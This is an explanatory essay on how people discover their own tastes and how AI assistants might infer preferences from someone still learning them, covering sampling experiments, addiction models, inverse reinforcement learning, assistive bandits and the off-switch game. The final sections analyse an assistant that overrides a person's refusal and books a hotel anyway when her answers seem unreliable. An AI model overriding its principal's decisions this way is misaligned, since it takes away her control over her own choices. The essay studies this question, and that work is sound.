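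Players tried most of the fruits, but many didn't try them all. Only 16 per cent of those who played ten rounds and 50 per cent of those who played twenty had tried every fruit by the end. Lack of time doesn't fully explain this in the longer game, since three quarters of its players tried nothing new in the last five rounds. By then, 58 per cent had found every fruit that was better than bread. In the final round, players of the longer game earned only about 95 per cent of what they could have earned with full knowledge.

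The players' mistakes also became one-sided. At the start, their guesses were too high about as often as too low. By the end, their guesses were too low by an average of 2.9 points in the short game and 2.0 in the long one. Like Alice, they rarely corrected a guess that was too low, because they avoided those fruits.

Some results show that players at least roughly understood the value of information. When the guesses were less reliable, players were rightly more willing to try fruits with low guesses, because a fruit that looks bad is more likely to be good if the guess could be far off. But in the first round, people in the longer game tried fewer of the available fruits than people in the shorter game did, even though they had more to gain from exploring early. In about a fifth of all choices, players bought a fruit they had already tried when a better one they had also tried was available,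 so inattention or error probably accounts for some of the lost points.

The experiment is good evidence about whether people bother to sample, but not about how real tastes work, because the researchers assigned the values and a single purchase revealed them. People should discover acquired tastes less often. For the woman with 30 occasions, the nibble is six unpleasant servings. Delaney and colleagues say in the 2018 draft that discovery would be even less likely if people needed several experiences to learn their taste for a good. They also compare houses, jobs and life partners to goods with a very large nibble.

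### Experience that teaches little

Someone can eat a food many times and still not find out whether she likes it. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, study a consumer who usually has things in combination. They write her enjoyment on occasion t as

uₜ = α + x₁β₁ + … + xₙβₙ + εₜ

where each x is the amount of one good in the combination, each β is how much she really likes that good, α is a baseline that she knows, and ε is random variation. She knows the amounts and notices her total enjoyment, and from all her past experiences she estimates the βs by least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data.

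Suppose she thinks coffee is worth 5 to her and the cream is worth 1, when each is worth 3. She expects 6 from a cup with cream and on average gets 6, so a hundred such cups would leave both mistakes in place. One cup of black coffee would begin to correct them. Della Lena and colleagues show that she learns the most from single goods, and that a seller who knows her mistakes can design combinations like this one to keep her from learning.

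A seller can slow an agent's learning about her own tastes, even without knowing what she gets wrong about them, by offering more of what she already has most often, in the usual combinations. Recommender systems tend to do something similar by favouring popular items. The agent learns fastest from combinations that break up her habits. A listener whose playlists always put opera arias between film themes might learn more about her taste for opera from an evening of only opera.

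But this advice assumes that her tastes are fixed. Someone who is acquiring a taste for coffee may need cream to make the early cups bearable. She then has to choose between a more pleasant way to learn to like coffee and a clearer test of whether she likes it yet.

### What an onlooker can infer from an experiment

*Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) examines what people's choices reveal while they are still learning their own tastes. In Cooke's example, a consumer knows how much she likes the bus, but Uber has just arrived in her city. With both available, she takes the bus. When she learns that she will face the same choice for several more weeks, she takes an Uber. Cooke explains the second choice as an experiment, because what she learned from it could now help her later. An economist who inferred her preferences directly from these choices would say that she contradicted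 herself.

He therefore has Alice rank pairs, each consisting of something to consume today and a menu to choose from tomorrow. In a simplified notation, the value of consuming c today and choosing from menu A tomorrow is

W(c, A) = Σᵤ μ(u) × [u(c) + δ × max E(u′(a) | u′(c) = u(c))]

where μ(u) is her probability that u is her utility function, δ is the weight she gives to tomorrow, and the maximum is over the options a in the menu. The last term describes how she learns. Once she knows how much she enjoyed c, she discards every utility function that disagrees, and picks whatever looks best on those that remain.

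Suppose the bus is worth 5 to her, Uber is equally likely to be worth 2 or 7, and δ is 1. If she will walk tomorrow, she should take the bus today, since Uber averages only 4.5. If she will choose between them again tomorrow, she should take Uber today. Taking the bus on both days gives 10. Uber gives an average of 4.5 today, and tomorrow she can take Uber again if it turned out to be worth 7 or the bus for 5 if it didn't, for an average total of 10.5.

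The best option to try first can be one that looks worse than the alternative. Cooke describes a renter who doesn't know how much he values space compared with low rent. A small, cheap flat scores 0.56 whatever his tastes, so he would learn nothing about them by living there. A large, expensive flat scores 0.36 or 0.6, depending on his tastes, and averages 0.48 if he thinks the two equally likely. If he takes a short lease on the large flat, he scores 0.08 less on average during the lease, but gains an average of 0.02 in each later period because he might find that it suits him better. If he doesn't discount the future, he should try the large flat when he will be renting for more than four periods afterwards.

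When someone experiments like this, an onlooker can infer that she is unsure which option she likes better. If she doesn't experiment, the onlooker can't infer that she is certain, because she may be unsure and think a trial isn't worthwhile. In Cooke's example, a doctor prescribes different antidepressants to two patients with identical symptoms, one of whom will return regularly and one of whom probably won't. The difference suggests that the doctor is experimenting with the patient who will return, whose treatment can change later.

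With richer data, an onlooker can recover all of Alice's probabilities. Let the worst outcome have utility 0 and the best have utility 1, and suppose Alice thinks Uber is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.7. She will ride today, and the onlooker asks how much she would value a choice tomorrow between Uber and a sure thing worth β. If β is below 0.3, she will take Uber whatever she learns, so the choice is worth 0.5. If β is above 0.7, she will take the sure thing, so the choice is worth β. In between, she will take Uber only if today's ride shows it is worth 0.7, so the choice is worth 0.35 + 0.5β. A graph of these values against β bends at 0.3 and 0.7, the two utilities she thinks possible. Its slope between them is 0.5, her probability that Uber will turn out to be worth 0.3.

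The onlooker can use these methods to learn what Alice thinks she might like, but he still has to wait for her ride to learn whether she likes it. The methods also assume that Alice learns the full value of a thing by consuming it once, and that consuming it doesn't change how much she will enjoy it later. These assumptions exclude acquired tastes, and they imply that the woman who returned to vanilla after a single serving at −3 made no mistake.

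But one of Cooke's conditions suggests a way to detect an acquired taste. If today's consumption only gives Alice information, it can't change how much she values, today, being *committed* to a particular thing tomorrow, because she won't be able to use the information. Consumption that might give her a new taste can change that value. Suppose the woman with 30 occasions thinks it equally likely that she will or won't acquire the taste, and that without it every serving stays at −3. A commitment to eat the food on the seventh occasion is worth −3 to her if she skips the first six servings, but 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1 if she eats them. If someone's willingness to commit to an opera next year depends on whether they take a music course this year, that is evidence that they expect the course to change their taste as well as inform them. It isn't conclusive, since a liking for variety can also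 make tomorrow's enjoyment depend on what they do today.

### Trials that cannot be undone

In the cases so far, someone who dislikes what she tries can go back to what she had before. A bad trial therefore does her little harm, so it is often worth trying things she will probably dislike. Addictive drugs are the clearest case in which going back may be hard.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *Rational Addiction* (1988) extended the fixed-taste approach to drugs. In their model, a person's utility depends on how much of the drug she takes, on what else she consumes, and on a stock of "consumption capital" built up by her past use. She foresees all of this before she starts, so she has nothing to regret later. But many addicts do regret having started. Orphanides and Zervos's *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (1995) accounts for this by dropping the assumption of perfect foresight.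 It assumes instead that the drug harms some people more than others, that people are uncertain how much it would harm them, and that they update their beliefs correctly as they use it.

The value of trying a drug can depend heavily on whether the user can stop once she learns that she is prone to addiction. Suppose, using invented figures, that she would gain 60 in total if she isn't prone, and let q be her probability that she is. If she could stop as soon as she found out, at a total loss of 10, the expected value of trying the drug would be 60(1 − q) − 10q, which is positive for any q below about 0.86. If she learned the same thing only when she could no longer stop, and lost 100, the expected value would be 60(1 − q) − 100q, which is positive only for q below 0.375.

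According to Orphanides and Zervos, the people most likely to be drawn into a harmful addiction are those who are prone to it and believe that "it could not happen to them". With a q of 0.1, such a person would value trying the drug at 44 and start using it, reasoning correctly from her belief. She later regrets both the drug use and her original estimate of the danger. In the shopping game, too much optimism about an invented fruit led to one disappointing purchase, while too much pessimism could last for the whole game. With an addictive drug, optimism does the lasting damage, so "try it and see" is bad advice for anyone who might be prone and has no other way to find out.

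The addict's regret is informative because Orphanides and Zervos assume that her preferences are stable. When she says that starting was a mistake, she is judging that choice by the same standards she had when she made it. Their later theory, in *Myopia and Addictive Behaviour* (1998), partly drops this assumption, because the more of the drug someone has taken, the less weight she gives to her future. A heavy user could then regret too little, because she disregards the harms still to come.

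Continued use isn't good evidence of enjoyment either. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, argue that drug use is sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by a cue, such as seeing a place where the person used to take the drug. An onlooker who treated every purchase as a considered choice would overestimate how much the user likes the drug. In the vanilla eater's case, he underestimated how much she could come to like the new food, because she stopped trying it too early to find out.

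## Inferring a person's values while the person is still learning them

Suppose an assistant on the visitor's phone can see what she orders at the ice-cream counter and has to work out which flavours she likes. This is a case of value learning, and the visitor is the assistant's principal. During her first few days, she is also learning which flavours she likes. Both start with a prior and revise it after each scoop, so it might seem that any method that works for her should work for the assistant too.

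But they have different evidence. When she eats durian, she feels how much she enjoys it. The assistant sees only that she ordered it, and has to wait for her later orders to find out whether she liked it. If it learned from her orders alone, it could never know that she likes durian before she does. However, it may have records of many thousands of people, while she can question only the few at the stall.

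*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) builds on this second difference. It assumes that people's preferences vary along shared dimensions, and that users differ in how much each dimension matters to them. The assistant first learns from many user profiles, then adjusts to one person using her feedback. In the Beta calculation, this gives it a much better prior than the visitor could get by asking around, but it still has to determine w, the weight of other people's verdicts. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act unprompted, raises the concern that recommendations may depend too heavily on generalisations about groups. It adds that an assistant might learn that a person has no single stable preference, as we would expect if the person has not yet formed a taste.

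The assistant could also ask her, but that works well only after she has eaten the durian. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that AI agents usually treat the user as an expert who knows what she wants, and so respond to a vague request with clarifying questions she may be unable to answer. They built a shopping test in which a simulated user forms preferences during the conversation. None of the five leading models they tried got more than 56 per cent right after five turns. The models could find suitable products, but the simulated users learned too little about their own preferences.

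### Observing someone who already knows

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward function an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. A reward function gives each action in each situation a score, and the observer looks for scores that would make the behaviour sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives their two reasons for wanting to solve it: a solution might help to model how people and animals learn, and it might supply a reward function for building a machine that acts well in some domain. An assistant that knew the visitor's scores could use them to choose for her at a counter with different flavours, which it could not do by copying her past orders.

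Usually, though, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If she always orders vanilla, she may score it at 2 and durian at −8, or at 2 and 1.9, or she may score them equally and order vanilla out of habit. Researchers narrow the possibilities by assuming something about how scores lead to choices. The most common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, on which a person chooses action a with probability

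P(a) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ_b exp(β R(b))

where R(a) is its score, b runs over all the available actions, and β measures how reliably she picks the higher score. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if β is very large, she almost always picks the best. Suppose that β is 1 and that vanilla scores one point more than durian. She will then order vanilla about 73 per cent of the time. An observer who counts 73 vanilla orders in a hundred can work backwards, since ln(73/27) is about 1.

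On this assumption, the other 27 orders are slips by someone who knows that she prefers vanilla. That explanation is wrong for a newcomer, who may order durian on her first day as an experiment, or order vanilla for ten days because she has never tried durian. The calculation counts those ten orders against durian as heavily as ten vanilla orders from a woman who grew up eating durian.

When Russell introduced the problem to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Most later work studied the easier case, in which the person has finished learning and makes only random mistakes.

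### Helping someone who is still finding out

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, describe two problems in which a person faces a bandit problem, choosing repeatedly among options without knowing how much she will like each one. In the inverse bandit, an observer sees her choices but not her payoffs, and tries to infer how good each option is for her. In the assistive bandit, a machine makes the final choice each round. For example, she asks for a flavour, the machine orders that flavour or another, and she eats what arrives and finds out how much she likes it.

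If she already knew her tastes and made only random mistakes, the machine could simply order whatever she had asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its total regret would then stay below a fixed limit, however many rounds there were. For someone who has to learn the payoffs from scratch, even the best possible regret generally keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

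The same rule can go badly wrong if she is still learning. Suppose vanilla is always worth 2 to her. Durian is worth 9 on four days in five and −11 on the others, when the fruit is bad, so it averages 5 and she ought to order it. She is a greedy learner, meaning that she asks for whichever flavour has the better average so far. She tries durian on her first day and gets a bad one, so she asks for vanilla from then on. By the third day vanilla is her most frequent request, and the machine orders it. Because she now eats only vanilla, she learns nothing more about durian and keeps asking for vanilla, which further raises the machine's count for it. They go on getting 3 a day less, on average, than they would from durian.

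Chan and colleagues prove that a pairing of this kind has a nonzero chance of getting stuck. An expert's mistakes are independent, so they tend to cancel out over many requests, but a learner's early mistake determines what she experiences next. A machine that allows for this can do better. If she most often requests the flavour with the best record, the machine can order her most frequent request on most days and each other flavour occasionally, at longer and longer intervals. She will eventually eat enough durian to correct her average for it, and the loss from ordering the other flavours becomes negligible.

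The rest of their evidence comes from simulations. Each game lasted 50 rounds and had four options, each of which gave a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The simulated people followed one of five learning strategies, except for a sixth kind, included for comparison, who knew the probabilities but occasionally made mistakes.

In the first test, an observer watched five choices and then estimated the four chances. Chan and colleagues scored the estimate by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true values. The observer's prior treated all values as equally likely, which earns a score of 0. Under one strategy, the learner chose the option with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise chose at random. An observer who knew this scored 0.49, but one who assumed the learner was nearly an expert scored −0.23, which was worse than ignoring the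 choices and keeping its prior. The same happened with two of the other four strategies, presumably because the observer mistook tentative early choices for settled likings.

With four of the five strategies, an assistant trained on the same mistaken assumption left people with more regret than they would have had alone. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could be just as damaging. Over the 50 rounds, the nine-in-ten learner did about 2.2 points worse than she would have alone when her assistant had trained for people who choose each option in proportion to its chance of being the best. With an assistant that had the right model, she did about 2.1 points better. However, the assistant trained with the nine-in-ten learner helped people who followed any of the four strategies that left room for improvement.

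One of the worst learners was also one of the easiest to help. A "win-stay, lose-shift" person repeats her last choice if its reward was 1 and otherwise switches at random. On her own she never settles on one option. Even if her best option gives a reward nine times in ten, she leaves it about once every ten tries. But the assistant can tell what her last reward was from her next request, because she asks for the same thing again if it was 1 and for something else if it was 0. The assistant then has all the information she has and can apply the best available strategy for her. With its help her regret was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy that anyone followed unaided.

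Across all the strategies and some variants of them, people whose first five choices carried more information about the best option ended with lower regret when assisted (correlation −0.82). So a person who learns well alone isn't necessarily the easiest to help. However, the win-stay result depends on payoffs being either 1 or 0. A visitor who repeats any flavour she enjoyed would order it again whether the scoop was worth 4 or 9, so an assistant couldn't tell which it had been.

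In a variant of the game, the assistant moved first in each round and either picked an option itself or let the person pick, so it could observe her choice only by giving up its own. An assistant trained with a person who was still learning her tastes first picked the options evenly, which gave her a fair sample of each. It then let her choose for a while, and for the remaining rounds it picked what she seemed to like best. An assistant trained with a person who already knew her tastes skipped the sampling, because she had nothing to find out.

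### What a learner gives away

In simulations by Chan and colleagues, learning made a person's preferences harder to infer unless the observer accounted for the learning. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that an observer who does account for it can sometimes infer more about preferences from a learner than from an expert.

Their simplest example works like a vending machine with two buttons. The left button should give an apple and the right one a banana, but with some probability the machine swaps them. Suppose the person scores the fruit she likes at 1 and the other at −1, and β is 1. If the machine is reliable, an expert who likes apples presses left 88 per cent of the time, from the first press onwards. If it swaps the fruit half the time, both buttons are equally good for her, and her presses are no evidence of which fruit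 she likes.

A newcomer doesn't know what the buttons do, so her first press is random and reveals nothing about her taste. If it gives her an apple and she likes apples, she raises her estimate for that button and presses it again with a probability of 73 per cent. If she dislikes apples, the probability is 27 per cent. An observer who started at even odds and saw her get an apple and repeat the press would therefore put the probability that she likes apples at 73 per cent. This holds however unreliable the machine is. Even when the buttons make no difference, the observer can infer her taste from her mistaken belief that one of them is better.

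Giles and Chan then ran simulations in which an agent moved around a five-by-five grid. There were 25 possible reward functions, so the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4 per cent. Agents that learned revealed more than experts if their choices were noisy, and less if their choices were reliable. If the observer mistook a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner, its probability for the true reward function was barely above 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations. It could do much better even if it was wrong about the details of how the agent learned. With one type of learner, the observer gave the true function a probability of at least 20 per cent under a wide range of wrong settings. These were small artificial worlds, and people may not learn in any of the ways that the observer considered.

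How soon someone gives up on an option can also reveal *how much* worse it is. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) works this out for standard bandit strategies. One such strategy scores each option by its average so far plus a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the option is tried more, and picks the highest score. Someone who follows it returns to a slightly inferior flavour many times before dropping it, but drops a terrible one quickly. An option twice as far behind the best gets roughly a quarter as many tries. An observer could not learn how much worse the other flavours are from an expert who orders vanilla every day.

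Guo and colleagues also prove that, whatever strategy the person uses, the observer's error about an inferior option can't in general shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times she tries it. To halve the error, she would have to try it four times as often. So the sooner she stops eating things she dislikes, the less an observer can learn about how much she dislikes them.

Some sensible learners don't reveal this information. Suppose the visitor decides in advance to order at random for ten days and then stick to whichever flavour she enjoyed most. Her random orders don't depend on how much she enjoys each flavour, and her final choice shows only which one she enjoyed most. Guo and colleagues use a learner of this type to show that low regret isn't enough for an observer to infer the learner's values. Their method works because the observer knows the person's exploration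 rule. If the observer knows only how often she tried each option, its error doesn't shrink with time.

### A person who always orders vanilla

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Russell and a colleague, examines what an observer could infer from much weaker assumptions about how a person learns. In the paper's example, a user of a film service tries a range of genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers most. She sees each payoff, but a predictor sees only her choices and has to estimate her reward function R at every step.

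They first assume only that her average regret vanishes. If a* is her best option and aₜ is what she chooses on day t, her regret over T days is

Reg(T) = T · R(a*) − [R(a₁) + … + R(a_T)]

and the assumption is that Reg(T) is at most f(T), where f(T)/T goes to 0 as T grows. For example, her regret might never exceed √T. She could then lose up to 10 points in the first 100 days and up to 100 in the first 10,000, so her average daily loss would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The assumption doesn't specify how she learns.

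For such a person, no prediction method can guarantee to recover the scores of all her options. An example with a woman who orders vanilla every day is enough to prove this. Suppose the only flavours are vanilla and durian, and there are two possible reward functions. On the first, both flavours score 0.5. On the second, vanilla scores 1 and durian 0. No flavour scores higher than vanilla on either function, so her regret is exactly 0 and she satisfies the assumption.

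Her orders are identical in the two cases, so the predictor must give the same estimates in both. The safest estimate is halfway between them, with vanilla at 0.75 and durian at 0.25. Each score is then off by 0.25, whichever reward function is the true one. Any other estimate would be further off in one of the two cases. Over T days, the predictor's errors therefore add up to at least 0.25T in the worse case, and its average error never falls, even if it watches her for fifty years. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues first prove this for the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores, which gives about 0.35 a day with two flavours.)

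The woman in the proof doesn't seem to learn anything. She is an expert or has been lucky, and her choices leave the same ambiguity about her values that inverse reinforcement learning has always had. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who recovered more from people whose exploration method they knew. It shows that an observer can't rely on vanishing regret alone, because a person's regret may vanish without her ever revealing what she thinks of the options she passes over.

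The observer *can* recover her best option with a simple method. Each day, the predictor gives a score of 1 to whatever she chose the day before and 0 to everything else. Anyone who acted on its estimates would copy her a day late. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the copier's regret is at most f(T) + 1, with the extra 1 for the first day, when there is nothing to copy. For example, if she loses at most 10 points in 100 days, the copier loses at most 11. A similar result holds when her situation changes from day to day, if the predictor records her last choice in each situation.

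Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that knowing only the best option might not be very useful. If the counter runs out of vanilla, the assistant can't tell whether a visitor would prefer durian, strawberry or going home. Even the guarantee of finding the best option assumes that her average regret falls over time. But like many players in the shopping game run by Delaney and colleagues, she may never try something better than her usual order. She then loses the same amount every day, so her average regret doesn't fall, and an assistant that copied her would miss the better option too.

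### A person who sometimes orders something else

The observer can recover much more from someone who keeps trying everything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a person who applies the Boltzmann rule to her *estimates* of the options' rewards instead of their true values. The better an option seems to her, the more likely she is to choose it, but no option's probability ever drops to zero. They assume that her estimates approach the truth fast enough that their cumulative error grows more slowly than the number of days.

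The predictor then only has to treat the share of days on which she has chosen each option as her probability of choosing it, and work backwards through the formula to estimate the scores. If β is 1 and she has ordered vanilla on 73% of days, it estimates that vanilla scores about 1 more than durian. Her early orders are misleading because they reflect poor estimates, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the predictor's average error about every option's score goes to zero. If the total error in the woman's own estimates grows no faster than √T, the predictor's total error grows only slightly faster than √T.

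They measure success in three ways, and have proofs for only some of the combinations:

| What the predictor tries to recover | Vanishing average regret | Boltzmann choices from improving estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Her best option | Proved possible | Conjecture |
| How likely she would be to choose each option, if she knew her rewards and followed the Boltzmann rule | Proved impossible | Conjecture |
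| The score of every option | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

Both conjectures cover a single repeated choice as well as changing situations. The hardest task in the right-hand column has a proven guarantee, while those for the other two are only conjectured. The proof does imply some guarantee for the easier tasks, because a predictor whose scores are all nearly right can't be far wrong about the best option. The conjectures claim more specifically that the total error grows no faster than √T, with no penalty for options the person rarely chooses.

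That penalty is a serious weakness of the result they did prove. Suppose she orders durian about once in a hundred days. If she orders it once in the first hundred days, the predictor puts vanilla ahead by ln(99/1), or 4.6. If she happens to order it three times, the gap is ln(97/3), or 3.5. The proof also covers only the days after she has tried every option at least once, and trying them all could take years if the menu is long.

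The predictor also has to know β. If β is 2, the same 73 orders imply a gap of only 0.5. It is also hard to believe that people choose this way, because the Boltzmann rule requires someone who is certain that durian makes her gag to keep ordering it at a fixed rate forever. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the rule isn't a model of learning or exploration. The learning comes entirely from the added assumption that her estimates improve.

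### What she likes and what she believes

An observer could instead try to recover what the learner currently believes about her options, as Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) propose in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*. They point out that a learner's beliefs drive her choices, and that without further information, her choices can reveal nothing about rewards beyond those beliefs. If the visitor wrongly expects to hate durian, an observer can learn from her orders that she expects to hate it, but not that she is wrong.

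They study people who choose each option roughly in proportion to how likely they think it is to be the best. The observer can use those proportions, and the number of times a person has tried each option, to calculate how much better she believes her favourite is than the others. It also has to know how uncertain she was at the start and how much her enjoyment varies from one scoop to the next.

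The calculation works only while she is still exploring. Suppose there are two flavours, she is equally uncertain about both, and her beliefs are normally distributed. If the observer puts her probability of ordering durian at 0.41 when it is really 0.40, its estimate of the gap moves from 0.51 to 0.46, measured in units of her uncertainty about each flavour. If it mistakes 0.01 for 0.02, the estimate moves from 4.7 to 4.1, about ten times as far for the same size of error. Once she has settled on vanilla, a wide range of beliefs about durian would produce almost the same orders. In one simulation, Petriconi and colleagues estimated the probabilities from batches of at least 500 choices, during which the learner's beliefs stayed fixed. A real person's beliefs would change over that many scoops of ice cream.

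A choice also depends on beliefs about the world. The visitor may pass the durian stall because she dislikes durian or because she thinks the fruit is out of season. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together, by searching for combinations of the three that would explain where she went.

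One of the biases is discounting the future so steeply at first that people abandon their plans. In the model, an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the discount. Suppose k is 1 and a vegetarian café is worth 12 to Alice. A doughnut shop is worth 10 at once and −6 a step later, when she regrets it. At the start of her walk, the café is five steps away and counts for 12/6 = 2, while the shop is three steps away and counts for 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3, so she sets out for the café. But her route passes the shop. At its door, the shop counts for 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café, two steps further on, counts for 12/3 = 4, so she goes into the shop.

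An observer who counted visits would conclude that Alice prefers doughnuts. The numbers above are invented, but Evans and colleagues gave their model three similar walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, even though she chose doughnuts more often. When 120 people were asked to explain a walk like Alice's, their favourite explanation was that she had given in to temptation. This suggests that the model's inferences about such cases resemble people's, though it doesn't show that either are correct.

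Redescription turns ignorance of one's own taste into ignorance of a fact, so the model could in principle include a visitor's false belief that she would dislike durian, just as it could include her false belief that a shop is open. She will correct her belief about the shop when she finds the door locked, but her belief about durian only if she eats some. An observer may therefore wait a long time for evidence of whether she dislikes durian or wrongly thinks she would.

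Beliefs about the future cause another confusion. Developers of AI systems often show people two short sequences of events and ask which they prefer. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that the usual way of interpreting the answers ignores what people expect to happen *after* each sequence. They would score a sequence by

r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1) + V(s_T)

where each r is the reward at one step and V(s_T) is how much further reward the person expects from the state in which the sequence ends.

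Suppose someone is choosing between five weeks of a music course and five weeks at the pub. The course is worth −2 a week to her, but she expects 30 from the years of opera afterwards, for a total of 20. The pub is worth 1 a week and she expects 5 afterwards, for a total of 10. She picks the course. An assistant that counted only the five weeks would conclude that she enjoys the lessons more than the pub, and might book her more lessons for their own sake. If it used the full formula and had enough comparisons, it could separate her dislike of the lessons from the value she expects afterwards.

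Marklund and Van Roy prove that the rewards recovered in this way represent her real goals even if her expectations are mistaken. She may never come to love opera, but the assistant would still be right about what she wanted. Their proof assumes she believes that the effects of any short sequence eventually fade. Someone who takes the course because she expects it to change her taste permanently believes the opposite, so the theorem as it stands doesn't cover her.

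### A fixed reward and a changing taste

All these models assume that the person has a single reward function that stays the same while she learns about it. This assumption fits durian, but for chilli or opera the observer may be trying to estimate a fixed reward that doesn't exist.

Suppose that the visitor prefers vanilla by 1 point for fifty days and then, as she gets used to durian, prefers durian by 1 point for the next fifty. With β at 1, she orders vanilla about 73 per cent of the time in the first half and 27 per cent in the second. A predictor that weighs all hundred days equally would infer that she is indifferent, although she had a preference on every one of them. A predictor that used only recent orders would track the change, but it would have less data and couldn't distinguish a change in her taste from a correction to her estimate of it.

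One remedy is to treat her experience as part of her situation. The reward function then scores durian differently for someone who has never eaten it and someone who has eaten it twenty times, much as a deeper utility function would. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the situation, so this formally fits their framework. But their guarantee for Boltzmann choices relies on the person facing the same situation repeatedly, and she can eat her fourth durian only once. If she accepts it, her situation becomes that of someone who has eaten four, and the predictor has only one durian order from which to estimate a probability for the earlier situation.

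The assistant could fill the gap with records of other people eating their fourth durian, which would make good use of its one clear advantage over the visitor. However, like the testimony of people who persisted with chilli, these records would leave out most of those who gave up early, and the visitor may well resemble the people left out.

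## When an assistant should defer, offer a trial or leave a taste alone

When the visitor reaches the counter, an assistant that can't yet tell what she likes has to choose whether to order for her, ask her, buy her a small taste, or do nothing. In the best-known argument about this choice, Russell and his co-authors concluded that a machine unsure of a person's values does better by letting the person decide.

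### Why an unsure machine gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a game between a human and a robot with an off switch. The robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know U, the value of its plan to her. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0 to her, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she allows the plan when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative.

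Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example of Russell's. An assistant could book Alice into an expensive hotel, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, she approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

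The gain of 8 comes from the bad bookings that she prevents. They have a probability of 0.4 and would cost her 20 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a rational human never loses by waiting, and that it gains whenever the plan could turn out either good or bad for her. The size of the gain is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

which for the hotel is the smaller of 18 and 8. The reasoning is the same as for the free spoonful of durian, since her answer is free information about what she wants. The gain shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If the booking is worth between −10 and +90, booking at once yields 40 and asking yields 40.5.

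All this assumes that Alice knows whether she wants the hotel. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly assumes that the human knows her utility "by definition". It adds that whether the machine should defer depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in hers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

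The approach can work well when the person knows what they want. In a human study for *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helped people build structures in Minecraft without being told what they were building, and they needed significantly fewer actions than they did alone. But the visitor at the durian stall, unlike a builder with a house in mind, may have no goal for the assistant to work out.

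### Asking someone who does not know her own taste

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann rule. If she is error-prone enough to approve a plan that would lose her 5 units of utility about 38 per cent of the time, she will approve one that would lose her 40 units only about 2 per cent of the time. This model of someone who is careless about small things doesn't fit the visitor, who could easily refuse a fruit that she would love.

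Neth uses a kind of error that fits Alice better, where the probability of a misleading answer doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If the hotel is worth between −10 and +90, the assistant should book without asking when more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading.

The same idea applies to Russell's original range, although neither he nor Neth does the following sums. Suppose that Alice's answer is right with probability q. If the hotel is good for her, she approves it with probability q, and if it is bad, she approves it with probability 1 − q. Asking and then obeying her is worth

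18q − 8(1 − q) = 26q − 8

which is more than 10 only if q is above 18/26, or about 0.69. For a familiar kind of hotel she would surely do better than that. For an acquired taste she might not, given how poorly people in Kahneman and Snell's experiment predicted changes in their own liking for yoghurt.

Neth distinguishes obeying an answer from learning from it. An assistant that hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself never expects to lose by asking. But if q is 0.6 and she refuses, the booking is still worth 5 to her on average, so the assistant makes it anyway. Neth is not much reassured that such an assistant always listens, since it sometimes overrides the answer.

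A trial can be better than booking at once or asking Alice. If one cheap night would show her exactly what the hotel is worth to her, the assistant could expect 18 minus the cost of the trial, which is better than booking at once if the trial costs less than 8. If q is 0.8, asking her yields 12.8, so the trial would also have to cost less than 5.2 to be better than asking. If the same choice will come up ten times, one trial could be worth up to 80. Chan and colleagues found with the assistive bandit that a machine can also help by getting people to sample options they would have neglected.

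These sums leave out Alice's right to decide for herself. An adult may refuse a hotel, or a durian, for a poor reason or for none. One could subtract a penalty for overruling her. When q is 0.6, any penalty above 5 would make the assistant obey. But someone who believes she has this right won't agree that an expected benefit of 6 is enough to override it. Offering a trial avoids most of this difficulty, because she can refuse the trial too.

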